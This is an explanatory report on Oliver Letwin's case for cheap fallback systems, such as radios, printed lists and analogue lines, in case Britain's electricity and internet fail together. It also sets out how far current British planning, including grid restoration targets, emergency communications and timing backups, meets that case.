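# Oliver Letwin's proposals for resilience against systemic technology failure

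## Letwin's book and how Britain plans for emergencies

Sir Oliver Letwin, a former British cabinet minister, was responsible for national resilience (the country's ability to withstand and recover from civil emergencies) from late 2011 until July 2016. In *Apocalypse How?* (2020) he argues that Britain now runs almost everything on electricity and the internet, and should keep simpler ways of providing basic services for when both fail. He has since made this case to a House of Lords committee in 2021 and the public inquiry into Covid-19 in 2023, though he has changed his mind on some points.

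Letwin was the Conservative MP for West Dorset from 1997 to 2019. Under David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, he was Minister for Government Policy in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. For the last two years he was also Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title whose duties took him about an hour a month. In practice, his job was to sort out whatever Cameron wanted sorted out. In the Institute for Government's *Ministers reflect Oliver Letwin* (2016), he described himself as partly a "Mr Fix It" and said he had known of no job description. Nobody formally assigned resilience to him. He became involved through the crises he dealt with, and it remained a small part of his many responsibilities.

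### How the system works

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the legal basis for most British emergency planning. One part requires the emergency services, councils and parts of the health service to assess the risks in their area and plan for them. It also requires companies such as electricity networks and telephone operators to cooperate and share information. These bodies plan together in local resilience forums, one for each area. Another part lets ministers make temporary regulations with the force of law when an emergency has happened or is about to happen.

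In Letwin's time and for some years afterwards, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office was the central unit that planned for emergencies and coordinated the response to them. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, explained its methods in the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). Every two years or so, the Secretariat assessed the most serious risks to the country, from terrorism to flooding to animal disease. The 2019 edition covered about 130. Departments scored each risk for likelihood and impact, panels of outside experts challenged the scores, and ministers signed off the result. The full assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version called the National Risk Register, which contains the great majority of the same risks.

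Solar storms and failure of the electricity grid were both on the register when Letwin was minister, so Whitehall knew about them. But the method was poorly suited to rare events. It left out anything below a minimum likelihood (a large meteor strike was on the borderline), and the 2019 edition looked only two years ahead. Hargreaves argued that the short horizon gives planners more specific guidance and that two years is long enough to improve the response to most emergencies. Lord Rees, a committee member who had co-founded a Cambridge centre on extreme risks, was unconvinced. If a pandemic has somewhat less than a 5% chance of arriving in any year, he asked, why not buy protective equipment that keeps for ten or twenty years? The arithmetic supports him. A steady 5% a year comes to about 10% over two years and 64% over twenty, so a stockpile that looks unnecessary over the shorter period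 can look clearly worth buying over the longer one.

Each risk on the list has a lead government department, whose secretary of state is accountable for the plans and has to pay for them from the same budget as the department's other work. The Secretariat could put pressure on a department whose planning looked weak, but Hargreaves said it carried out no formal audit.

Ministers and officials direct the response to a serious emergency through COBR, meetings named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. In what Letwin calls a whole-system emergency, the effects spread across too many services for any single department to manage. The prime minister would then normally chair COBR, so the department that wrote the plan might not run the response.

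### What Letwin learned as minister

Letwin knew almost nothing about emergency planning when he started. He began learning about it when fuel-tanker drivers threatened to strike, an episode he described in his oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In COBR, he found that the government had no proper preparations for coping with a fuel shortage or preventing one. He also found that the emergency powers in the 2004 Act were meant for handling an emergency, whereas he wanted to prevent one.

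The Act does cover an emergency that is about to occur, but it forbids regulations that would ban a strike, and a regulation alone would not deliver petrol to filling stations. Somebody had to work out which tankers would go where, and the only people Letwin could find to do it were in the army. Letwin says in *Witness Statement of Rt Hon Sir Oliver Letwin* (2023) that the armed forces knew how to think through exactly what it would take to move oil from ports to garages. The idea was that if fuel kept arriving, the strike would have little effect, so the drivers would have little reason to call it.

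The strike didn't happen, and Letwin believes the planning prevented it. He gave this account more than a decade later, and it leaves out whatever part talks between the union and the employers played. It seems safer to conclude only that the government had a law, a committee room and guidance documents, but still had no way of delivering petrol.

He came away suspecting that there were other gaps like it, and in 2012 he began a series of reviews to find them. Letwin lists the subjects as flooding, cyber attack, breakdown of critical machinery at sensitive sites, failure of the National Grid, closure of the docks, shortage of gas, and space weather, which means disturbances from the sun that can damage electrical systems. Most of these concern critical national infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. Officials in the Secretariat had told him that this was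 the area of national life they thought least well prepared. (They also told him that he could leave pandemic influenza to the Department of Health, advice he now regrets taking.)

For his review, Letwin sat down with the people who ran the grid, the regional electricity networks, the telephone system, the ports and airports, and the supply chains for critical chemicals, and questioned them for hours at a time. Ministers conducting reviews usually rely on papers from officials. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he worked in an "inquisitorial mode", much as the inquiry's barrister was then questioning him. He wanted to know whether the things described in the guidance physically existed. He said he could not run an electricity system, but by the end he had heard enough answers to suspect what people weren't telling him.

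Letwin gave the inquiry an example of what he was looking for. A council might keep an emergency reserve of diesel, which would fuel its vans but not the petrol cars that care workers drive to visit people at home. Spotting this takes an afternoon, but getting a petrol reserve into place means chasing somebody about it day after day. Letwin admits that he often didn't have time for this because he had so many other duties.

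The reviews also covered only operators in England, though Letwin discussed the grid with the Scottish government and with the French, whose networks connect to it. They did not settle the question that came to worry him most, which was whether the authorities could still talk to each other if the National Grid went down. He spent much of his last two years in office on that question, and in 2023 he was "by no means confident" that the arrangements were yet in place.

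### The book and its scenario

Letwin left the government in July 2016, and Brexit soon took up most of its attention. In *Oliver Letwin's Apocalypse*, he told Byrne that, as far as he could tell, the push for fallback solutions had rather been lost at that point. He wrote the book to interest the media and the public, hoping that politicians would follow. It came out on 5 March 2020, less than three weeks before the first Covid lockdown.

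Letwin's argument starts from the growing reliance of separate services on the same electricity and internet networks, called network convergence in this report. He looks back to the late 1970s, when the telephone system had its own power supply. Telegrams and telex, which banks used to send each other money, each had their own network. Cars ran on petrol, and people paid with cash or cheques. Many power stations had "black-start capability", meaning they could start up by themselves after a grid failure. If one of these systems had failed, the others would probably have kept working.

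By 2020 most of that separation had gone. Payments, messages and the public services' working instructions travelled over internet-based systems, which need electricity, and the grid had far fewer power stations that could restart on their own. British companies were still running the old telephone service in 2020, although they had announced its closure, so Letwin was premature in writing that it had already disappeared. He expects that by the late 2030s there will be electric and driverless cars, no cash, and frail people living at home under continuous electronic monitoring.

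Letwin doesn't think any of this was foolish. A medieval manor grew its own food and drew its own water, so it could lose contact with the next town for weeks without much trouble, but it was helpless against a bad harvest or the Black Death. Large networks let a modern country send help quickly to wherever a flood or an epidemic strikes. They protect against local disasters, but they also make a general one possible. Letwin compares this with the banking crisis of 2008, when the links that normally kept each bank safe spread the failure of Lehman Brothers across two continents.

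The story shows what the general disaster might look like. It opens at midnight on 31 December 2037 with Bill Donoghue, the duty officer at the Bank of England, filling in online time sheets. Williams (2020) recounts in *Why we are fatally unprepared when crises strike* that the lights go out, Donoghue's phone loses its signal and the internet drops. A pulse of electromagnetic energy from the sun has brought down the National Grid and affected satellites. Financial markets and news broadcasts stop. Byrne describes a character who can't drive onto the M4 motorway because the car has to register by satellite first and would slow to a halt if it went on without registering. Satellite navigation has gone as well, so finding another way home is difficult.

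According to *Disaster Management in a Crisis* (Clark, 2020), Britain in the story has given up its backup communications because they cost money and because the networks seemed so robust that nobody thought a total failure likely. Emergency crews can't talk to one another, and hospitals fill up. Councils know that vulnerable people need visiting, but the names and addresses are on computers that no longer work. The power is off for five days, and many thousands of people die, a large share of them old or frail.

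Chapters of this story alternate with chapters of analysis. Letwin calls the story a parable, one of many he could have told to make the same point, and the analysis is meant to persuade readers that the events could really happen. Williams found the pacing of the fiction jarring and some of the technical passages self-indulgent.

The disaster in the book is more restrained than the announcement by its publisher, Atlantic Books (2019), which promised that law and order would collapse along with the grid. Letwin told Byrne that he had deliberately avoided "the lurid end of it", including riots and a massive cyber attack, because he didn't want readers to dismiss the book as an extreme case. He was looking for risks far worse than a local inconvenience but less extreme than a giant meteor or nuclear war, about which civil planning could do very little. The care of frail people at home suited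 him because it is so ordinary. Carers need to be able to travel, telephone and look up addresses, and if they can't do so in a cold spell, people start dying after only a few days.

As evidence that the scenario is plausible, Williams points to the solar storm of 1859, known as the Carrington event, and to a pulse that missed the Earth by a few days in 2012. Letwin cites the cyber attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. These are good evidence that something could knock out a grid, but much weaker evidence that a whole country could lose power for five days in winter, as the scenario requires. The Ukrainian attacks cut off large areas for hours at a time. Letwin doesn't estimate how likely the longer national outage is. The book does establish the chain of dependence fairly well, and that holds whatever causes the failure.

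Of everything in the story, ministers could most easily have changed the scrapping of the backups, and Letwin spends much of his first chapter on why they don't act. He lists five habits of mind, which he calls doctrines. Urgent business always comes first, and certain problems crowd out speculative ones. Ministers get no thanks for preventing a disaster, because nobody sees what they prevented, and those who try and fail are blamed more than colleagues who never tried. Finally, some official always suggests, politely, that the time is not yet ripe. Letwin concedes that no government document states any of this. He is generalising from conversations with ministers and officials, and from his own frustrations. In the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he said that he had struggled for years to interest colleagues outside the Ministry of Defence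 in resilience, and that the Treasury was the least interested.

Letwin's own government is an example. Dame Margaret Beckett, a former Labour minister giving evidence beside him, recalled that the incoming coalition cut the budget for flood defences in 2010, soon after major floods. Letwin agreed. He said ministers put more money in only after a couple of Christmases spent wading around flooded districts in Wellington boots. Williams complains more broadly that decisions by the governments in which Letwin served may have left critical networks more exposed. Floods recur often enough to embarrass a government into spending, but it might not get a second chance to prepare for a national grid failure.

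## Fallback systems and the case for paying for them

Letwin's central claim is that prevention will sometimes fail, so the country needs cheap ways of limiting the harm, whatever the cause. Williams reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had defended Britain against more than 1,800 major incidents between 2016 and early 2020. Letwin regards such work as one part of the answer. But even if cyber defences stopped 99.9% of 1,800 attacks, about two would still get through, and those defences can't prevent a solar storm.

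Letwin explained the idea of fallback systems most fully to the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in 2021. Planners will never know what is coming next, he said, and something may get past even good defences. So they should prepare for the consequences, such as hospitals struggling to stay open and people unable to travel or buy food, without worrying too much about the cause. He called this approach "make do and mend", and its aim is a rough service that gets people through the first days.

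### What he would keep in reserve

A fallback is a simpler way of providing a basic service that doesn't depend on the system that has failed. Clark lists several from the book: walkie-talkies, analogue telephone lines, and details of critical infrastructure that people can read without a computer. The councils in Letwin's 2037 story can't reach their own records, which is a reason to keep a printed list of vulnerable people as well. Somebody also has to keep checking that fallbacks still fit the way people live. Carers need fuel, for example, which at present mostly means petrol, but every car in the story is electric, so a petrol reserve would be useless by then.

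A radio is also useless if the people you need to reach don't have one. Byrne describes a near future in which most hospitals have backup generators, but only the army and a few similar organisations still have old-fashioned radios. Soldiers can talk to each other, but they can't find out where people most need their help. So the police, hospitals, councils and army would have to buy compatible equipment and practise using it together.

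Letwin extends this to what he calls "hidden public services". Clark gives the food supply chain and pharmacies as examples, along with enough airline capacity to bring home people stranded abroad. Private companies run these services, so ministers tend to forget that the public depends on them. Clark thought this happened in the spring of 2020, when the government seemed to notice the food suppliers' difficulties only after widespread reports of supermarket shortages. In a blackout, suppliers might be unable to take orders from shops, and customers without cash would be unable to pay. Companies would therefore have to do much of the preparation. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service who gave evidence beside Letwin in 2021, said that energy companies would do most of the spending in their sector, but only if regulators rewarded them for it.

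Clark says that in the book Letwin also imagines a long diplomatic effort to create a UN-based Convention on Global Network Protection. Such a treaty might discourage states from attacking each other's networks or help them to cooperate, but it couldn't stop a solar storm or be of use to a council with no working telephones. It would also take many years, whereas a council could print its lists this month.

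### Why duplicates are not enough

Redundancy means spare capacity or duplicate parts, such as a second cable to an office, that let the normal system keep running when one part fails. A battery-powered radio in the cupboard is a fallback rather than redundancy. O'Donnell asked for more redundancy in 2021, and it is the right answer for most everyday faults.

The trouble with duplicates is that they often share a weakness. Some invented figures (not Letwin's) show how much this matters. Suppose a council has two telephone systems, each of which fails 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are down together 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose that both also need the grid, which fails 0.5% of the time. The council loses its telephones whenever the grid fails, and also on the rare occasions when the grid is working but both systems break down anyway:

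0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.51%

That is about fifty times as often as the council would expect from the two systems alone. A third system of the same kind would make almost no difference, because it would also fail when the grid does. A crude radio that works only nine times in ten would help more, because it doesn't need the grid. With the radio, the council would be cut off about 0.051% of the time.

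Companies can easily miss shared weaknesses when each looks only at its own system. Dame Margaret Beckett told the Lords committee about her time in charge of preparing for the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. The telecoms companies said they could guarantee their service if they had water and electricity, and the electricity companies said the same, provided they had telecoms and water. Each promise may have been sound on its own, but because they depended on each other, together they did not guarantee either service.

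### Who would improvise

Equipment doesn't help much without people who can work out what to do with it. Letwin told the Lords committee that one of the big gaps was the lack of a "flexible response unit", a standing group of civilians who could quickly plan a way through an unfamiliar crisis. He was thinking of the threatened tanker drivers' strike, when a general's staff did the planning in about two weeks. They worked out how long it took to retrain a driver for a different kind of tanker, where the fuel would have to change vehicles, and how to stop anyone disrupting the journey. Letwin called this simple but very hard work. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was good at running COBR meetings and looking after strategies, but it didn't do this kind of planning.

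He thought the civil service already had enough capable people and needed only to organise and train them. Baroness McGregor-Smith, a committee member who had run service companies, was less sure. She said practical delivery was a separate skill, which some departments had to learn from scratch during Covid. If she is right, the unit would have to recruit from outside, which would cost more than Letwin implies.

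The unit would also be hard to keep. If nothing failed, its staff would spend years only practising, and sooner or later a minister would want them for something urgent. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, Letwin set up a team of about three officials to watch for diseases heading towards Britain, and they raised the alarm about Zika. He suspects that the government later moved them to planning for a no-deal Brexit, though he had left by then and admits he doesn't know.

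Letwin also wants the armed forces involved in both planning and response from the start. In his witness statement, he cites their work on the tanker dispute, on floods, and on Ebola in Sierra Leone, where they organised the safe disposal of infected bodies. He sees no serious danger to civil liberties so long as they provide logistical support to the civil authorities. But he recognises that logistical support has limits. He told the Lords committee that the military had built the emergency Covid hospitals extraordinarily well, but that nobody could then work out how to staff them. Soldiers may also be too busy to help in a blackout if a hostile state caused it.

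Another obstacle was arguments over who would pay, which often delayed military help even in ordinary emergencies. Letwin proposes a Treasury rule for cases where the prime minister signals that the armed forces are needed. The Ministry of Defence's charges would then automatically count as Annually Managed Expenditure, the category for costs that are hard to fix in advance, and would not come out of any department's fixed budget. The Bellwin scheme, through which central government helps councils with the costs of emergencies, is a precedent. The rule would probably end the haggling, though it would give departments less reason to keep the bill down.

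### Practising for it

Letwin has misjudged an untested system himself. Early in the Covid outbreak he told Byrne that Britain's public health system was "the equivalent of a fallback mechanism", and he was willing to bet that Public Health England would turn out to be very good at controlling the virus. Hallett (2024), the Covid inquiry's chair, found in *Module 1* that planners had paid far too little attention to building a system for testing, tracing and isolation that could grow to meet a pandemic. Britain had the experts Letwin admired, but they lacked the capacity to respond on that scale.

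In 2023 Letwin proposed at least two large exercises in each Parliament, or about one every two years. Each would simulate a whole-system emergency and involve central departments, regulators, public services, the devolved governments, councils and utilities. The armed forces, which regularly run exercises, would help design them and judge the results. Letwin accepts that exercises are expensive, distract ministers and may not match the emergency that eventually happens.

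Letwin's suggestion of roughly two emergency exercises per Parliament may be too few. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there are between five and ten major kinds of whole-system emergency, leaving aside their causes, and that two exercises per Parliament would be roughly enough to practise each kind once a decade. That is about right for five kinds, but with ten, each would be practised only once in 25 years. He also complained that officials may stay in a job for only 18 months, so hardly anyone at one exercise would have been at the last exercise of the same kind. Hallett has since recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, which would take up most of the two exercises per Parliament and leave little room for practising a blackout. She also wants each government to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. This seems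 at least as important as the number of exercises, since an exercise is mostly wasted if nothing changes afterwards.

Letwin would also use the exercises to improve local preparation. He suggests that every upper-tier council in England should keep a database of community groups in its area, with their contact details and what each could do in an emergency. Officials would compile it before an exercise and test it during the exercise. Some of this help is simple, such as when farmers spread salt or grit supplied by councils on winter roads that council lorries can't reach. Letwin's own story implies that councils should also keep a printed copy of the database, because they might not be able to open it during a technology failure.

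### Should planners ignore likelihood?

Letwin thinks governments neglect these measures partly because of how they calculate their value. At the Covid inquiry, the lead barrister read out a passage from the book in which Letwin says officials should plan for the worst outcomes "without worrying in the least" about the odds. In the same passage, he blames cost-benefit analysis, in which officials compare a measure's cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. Letwin explained that economists take an unlikely event, discount it heavily because it is far off, and conclude that it isn't worth worrying about.

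Discounting means giving less weight to money the further in the future it falls. It does shrink distant losses, but an invented example suggests that it doesn't shrink them to nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a £100bn loss in 50 years' time. The expected loss is £1bn. At a flat discount rate of 3.5% a year:

£1bn ÷ 1.035⁵⁰ ≈ £179m

So on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it would be worth spending up to £179m today to remove that risk entirely, or up to about £18m on a fallback that prevented only a tenth of the loss. The example also understates Letwin's case, because it assumes the solar storm would come in 50 years, when it could come sooner. If the same 1% chance is spread evenly over the period, the £179m rises to about £469m.

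Letwin is therefore wrong to think that this kind of calculation must go against him. The neglect he describes seems to have more to do with politics. He told the inquiry that the media and the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, are likely to call any unused stockpile a scandal, whether it cost £50 or £50bn. Beckett wanted more financial analysis, because it was hard to win an argument with the Treasury without good figures on the long-term cost of doing nothing. By 2021 Letwin was asking for something similar, which was more reasonable than his position in the book. He still said that discounting was unsuited to rare disasters, but he also wanted experts to investigate the costs and benefits of preparing for them.

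His better argument against relying on probabilities is that they may be badly wrong for rare events. O'Donnell recalled that before the 2008 crisis, financial models predicted that certain market movements would happen once in the life of the universe, and then two happened in a week. But planners can allow for such errors without ignoring likelihood altogether. In the example above, they need only judge whether the chance of the disaster is above 1%, the point at which an £18m fallback that prevents a tenth of the loss pays for itself.

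There is also a case for spending more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses. O'Donnell gave the usual reply that a government is big enough to bear its own risks without insurance. That works well for many small, separate losses, because most of them won't happen in the same year, but less well for a national blackout, which would hit the whole country at once.

If planners ignored likelihood, they would have no way of choosing between worst cases. They could always imagine a worse one, and money spent preparing for it would not be available for anything else. Schneier (2010) objects in *Worst-Case Thinking* that this approach gives rare events far more credence than they deserve and lets people justify what they already believed. In *Following the Science*, the philosophers Bradley and Roussos criticise even the milder "reasonable worst case" that British planners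 use. They argue that concentrating on it discards information ministers need and gives them no coherent basis for policy.

Planning for the worst doesn't always prepare a country for something milder. *Science and policy in extremis* (2020) describes how this went wrong early in the Covid pandemic. The country would have regretted aggressive measures in the spring of 2020 if a bleak enough scenario had come true, but as it turned out, people regretted not taking them sooner. A blackout could present the same kind of choice, since moving frail patients out of a hospital might prevent deaths if the power stayed off for five days but cause them if it came back in two hours. Most of Letwin's fallbacks avoid this problem, because a radio in a cupboard does no harm in a short power cut. The problem matters more for decisions people make once the emergency has begun.

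The Covid inquiry partly supported both sides. Hallett criticised planners for relying on single scenarios. Their 2019 assessment included an influenza pandemic killing 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease killing 200, but no pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid had passed 225,000. She recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk. But she also cited Letwin with approval and agreed that likelihood should carry less weight, a good deal more cautious position than his view that planners should not worry about it in the least.

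Her criticism does expose a weakness in preparing for consequences whatever their cause. The influenza planners had prepared to cope with mass illness and death but had given too little thought to stopping the disease from spreading. Letwin answered that a proper focus on impacts would have led them to testing, tracing and protective equipment, which almost any new virus would require. That is fair, but those measures would be no use in a power cut. Preparing for any cause works best for needs such as food and communication. Engineers restarting a grid would want to know whether a solar storm had damaged it or an attacker was still inside the control systems. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that planners should have thought harder about stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a practical plan for when all else fails.

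Letwin narrows the list of worst cases by leaving out disasters that nobody could remedy, and among the rest he favours cheap measures that would help with many different causes. These are good rules, but they make likelihood relevant again. If a solar storm, a cyber attack and an equipment failure each had an independent 0.2% chance of cutting off the power in a given year, a radio that worked in all three cases would have about a 0.6% chance of being needed. The radio is a better purchase than something that helps in only one case because the country is more likely to use it.

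Letwin told the inquiry that most of the steps Britain needs would cost tiny amounts, and he compared them with health spending of £150bn a year and a Covid bill that he put at £350bn to £450bn. Almost anything looks cheap beside those figures. Printed lists and walkie-talkies probably are cheap, but keeping analogue telephone lines across the country would mean paying for exchanges, cables and engineers every year, so the government would need a proper estimate of how much harm the lines would prevent.

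## What Britain has in place if power and telephones fail

According to The Record, Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, and the 2023 National Risk Register put the chance of a total grid failure at between 1% and 5%. Professional Security reported that the same edition allowed up to seven days to restore power, longer than the five-day blackout in Letwin's story. The current edition came out in July 2026, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still rates a national outage as unlikely but catastrophic. It warns that water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would quickly fail too. Officials now assess the risk of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but still assess deliberate attacks over two.

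The British government accepts that something like Letwin's scenario could happen, but it has done much more to prepare for restarting the grid than to provide what people would use in the meantime.

### Restarting the grid

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is the public corporation that runs Great Britain's electricity system. By 31 December 2026, it must be able to restore 60% of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all demand within five days. The government set this target, the Electricity System Restoration Standard, in 2021. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft from early 2026, says the industry will meet it and explains how.

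Most power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. NESO pays a few that can start without it. This is called black-start capability, and its decline worried Letwin. Each of these stations first powers a small stretch of network, known as a power island. The local network company then reconnects homes and businesses in blocks, because supply and demand have to stay in balance and a block that is too large or unpredictable can make the whole island collapse. As the island grows, its electricity reaches other power stations, which start up and add to the supply. Finally, engineers link the islands to restore the national grid.

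Speed matters a great deal in the second step. NESO assumes that the first block gets its power two and a half hours after the control room confirms the failure, and that others follow every ten minutes. At that rate, an island could take on 129 more blocks in the remaining 21.5 hours of the first day, compared with 86 if they followed every fifteen minutes. NESO also assumes that one attempt in twenty fails, and calculates that cutting this to one in a hundred would get the country to 60% about a quarter sooner.

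Power stations accounting for 60 of the 72 gigawatts under agreement with NESO have confirmed that by the deadline they will be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power. NESO considers this enough to meet the targets. But the targets allow five days, so a station still waiting for outside power on the fourth day might no longer be ready to help.

The forecast depends on a model, and an industry group that no longer meets set many of the model's assumptions. NESO scores the risk that these assumptions have drifted out of line at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the worst combined score on its list. It also worries about staff shortages. A related change to the industry's technical rules won't reach the regulator, Ofgem, until late spring 2027, although NESO (2026) considers it ideal but not critical for the change to be in force by the deadline. Engineers have tested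 parts of the process on the real network, but testing all of it would mean blacking out the country.

This is still a large improvement on having no binding target, and it would shorten the emergency Letwin describes. But some households could wait until the fifth day, and they would need another way to get help until then.

### What happened in Spain and Portugal

The closest real test came on 28 April 2025, when a cascading voltage surge brought down the grid across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 Spanish time. According to the European grid operators' inquiry, Portugal's transmission network was running again roughly 12 hours later and Spain's roughly 16 hours later. Engineers restored supply using hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power, along with electricity from France and Morocco.

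Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and card payments failed. Mobile service faded over the afternoon as the batteries at the masts ran down. Hospitals ran on generators, people with cash could still buy things in some shops, and many followed the news on car radios or battery-powered radios. These are the fallbacks Letwin recommends, and they worked with little preparation.

Backup systems in the Iberian blackout only had to work for an afternoon and a night, in mild spring weather. A hospital generator that runs well for 16 hours needs fuel deliveries to run for five days, and the drivers need working pumps at the depot. In a longer blackout, food spoils, carers run out of petrol, and people who could manage one cold night may not survive four. The Iberian grid was also largely undamaged. If a solar storm or an attacker had wrecked large transformers, engineers could not have restarted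 the grid just by reconnecting its parts.

Britain has some experience of longer outages, though over much smaller areas. The Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network* cites storms Arwen and Eunice in the winter of 2021–22, which cut power to thousands of homes. After Arwen, nearly 4,000 homes were without power for more than a week. Other areas still had electricity, so companies could send in engineers, generators and hot food. In a national failure, the people providing that help would have lost power too.

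Duplicate supplies can also fail to prevent disruption in a local failure. In March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow for most of a day. The airport had two other supply points, but reconfiguring its internal network to use them took hours. In its response to the National Energy System Operator's report on the fire, the UK government says it plans guidelines on power resilience for all critical national infrastructure. These will be most useful if they specify how quickly an operator must be able to switch supplies, as well as how many it must have.

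### How responders would talk to each other

The government's most direct answer to Letwin's worry about communications in a grid failure is the Resilient Voice System, a telephone network for emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an upgrade covers 47 sites, and officials expect to improve five more by the end of March 2027. The network could connect ministers with a few dozen important places, but it couldn't reach every hospital and council, let alone the care agencies in Letwin's story. Somebody would still have to carry messages onward from each site.

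Police, fire and ambulance crews have Airwave, a radio network separate from the public mobile system. They could use it in a blackout while its masts had backup power, though it doesn't connect them with everyone they might need to reach. The government plans to replace Airwave around the end of the decade with the Emergency Services Network, which will run over the mobile company EE's commercial network. Crews will be able to send video and data, which Airwave handles badly. But this is the kind of network convergence Letwin warns about, since a fault in EE's network could affect the public and the emergency services together. How much worse the change would make a blackout depends mainly on how long the new network's masts can run without the grid.

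The people restarting the grid would need telephones too. In its consultation, NESO warned power companies that mobiles and landlines might work only briefly after a national failure, and asked whether they had systems that could cope. Power stations have to test their voice systems, and NESO assumes in its model that the remote controls for the network will last at least 72 hours. Beckett found the same circular dependence between the telecoms and electricity companies before the millennium, but this time someone is asking about both sides of it and setting a deadline for answers.

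Local preparation is harder to judge. During 2025 and 2026, officials assessed how ready local resilience forums were for failures of telecoms, electricity and fuel supplies. The Cabinet Office reports that the assessments helped departments find gaps between local and national plans, but it doesn't list the gaps.

Radio remains the main fallback for messages to the public. Ruchica S (2026), in *What Is 'Black Sky' and Why Is the UK Preparing for Days*, reports that the BBC would rely on FM if power and phone signals failed together. The government is asking households to keep three days' worth of essentials, which is sensible advice but two days short of the restoration target. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* recommends that ministers drop their plan to switch off television broadcast through an aerial, because it reaches people who don't have the internet.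 A television needs mains power, so this would help more in an internet failure than in a blackout, while a battery radio would be useful in both.

### The end of copper telephone lines

Of Letwin's proposals, Britain has most clearly rejected keeping analogue telephone lines. A traditional corded telephone can work when the house has no electricity because it draws power through the copper line from the exchange, which has its own batteries and often a generator. A digital telephone connects to a broadband router, so it stops working in a power cut unless the household has a backup battery.

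Lord Clement-Jones (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, used Letwin's book to attack BT's replacement of its old telephone service with Digital Voice. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had sat on the Lords committee that questioned Letwin in 2021. He told the House of Lords that BT seemed to be introducing Digital Voice without anyone assessing the effect on national resilience. He said Britain seemed to be "heading for an emergency of exactly that type", referring to the book's opening story.

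Telephone companies argue that they have little choice but to close the old network. Its equipment is failing more often, spare parts are scarce, and the engineers who understand it are retiring. These problems also make it an unreliable backup in an emergency. Keeping it would help fewer households than it once did, because many people have given up their landlines or use cordless handsets that need mains power. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has treated the closure as the industry's decision and concentrated on protecting customers while it happens.

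Britain's telephone rules cover power cuts. The Cabinet Office's *Simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile forms of communication* notes that providers must take all necessary measures to give customers uninterrupted access to the emergency services. Under Ofcom's guidance, providers should offer a backup that lasts at least an hour, free of charge for people who depend on their landline, such as those with no mobile signal at home. An hour is enough for many ordinary power cuts but is less than 1% of a five-day outage.

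The people most at risk are the roughly 1.8 million who use telecare, such as a pendant that calls for help after a fall. After alarms failed when customers moved to digital lines, the main telephone companies agreed with the government in December 2023 to stop moving people against their will until better protections were in place. They also agreed to work towards batteries that last longer than an hour. In 2024 BT postponed the closure of the old network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, partly to give telecare users more time.

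Ofcom had considered power cuts, but mainly as something that happens to one household or street while everyone else stays connected, so Clement-Jones was too sweeping if he meant that nobody had considered them. His complaint is much stronger when applied to a national failure. But even copper lines would stop working once the exchanges ran out of fuel. For the cost of maintaining those lines, the government could probably do more by putting a radio and a volunteer in a known building in every neighbourhood, which people could walk to when their own telephones failed.

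### Timing and navigation

Banks use satellite navigation signals to record the time of transactions, and telephone networks use them to synchronise their equipment. Letwin told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) that officials had written a strategy for protecting these services. Although everyone agreed that the signals were vital, he said, an "almighty row" had broken out because no ministry had a budget for a backup or wanted to pay for one.

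Since then the government has at least assigned responsibility, creating a national office for positioning, navigation and timing in 2023 in what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has also backed a network of atomic clocks and plans for eLoran, which sends timing and navigation signals from powerful radio masts on the ground. Because eLoran doesn't use satellites, it may keep working when a solar storm or a jammer disrupts satellite signals. But the masts need electricity, and a van driver whose equipment reads only satellite signals couldn't use eLoran without a suitable receiver.

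The same department now coordinates planning for severe space weather, the cause of the disaster in Letwin's story. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond, including whether they would use a specific plan or a general one. It also found that officials had done little to test the plans through exercises. Space weather was one of the subjects Letwin had reviewed before he left office ten years earlier.

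### Fuel, gas and Letwin's own record

Britain is better prepared for a shortage of tanker drivers than it was when Letwin first had to deal with one. In the autumn of 2021, when panic buying emptied many filling stations, the government sent out soldiers and a reserve fleet of tankers. A blackout would be harder to deal with, because most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity. More tankers would help only if some stations also had generators and rules about whom to serve first. Those rules would need to give priority to carers as well as the police and ambulances.

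In his 2023 statement, Letwin also said that he had thought Britain's gas reserves too small while he was in office, and was distressed to see them shrink after he left. He was right that they shrank. In 2017 Centrica announced the permanent closure of Rough, an old gas field under the North Sea that held about 70% of the country's storage capacity. Centrica partly reopened it during the 2022 energy crisis, but stopped refilling it in 2025 because it was losing money. The conflict in the Middle East has since made supplies less certain, and in July 2026 the Cabinet Office promised an Energy Resilience Strategy before the end of the year.

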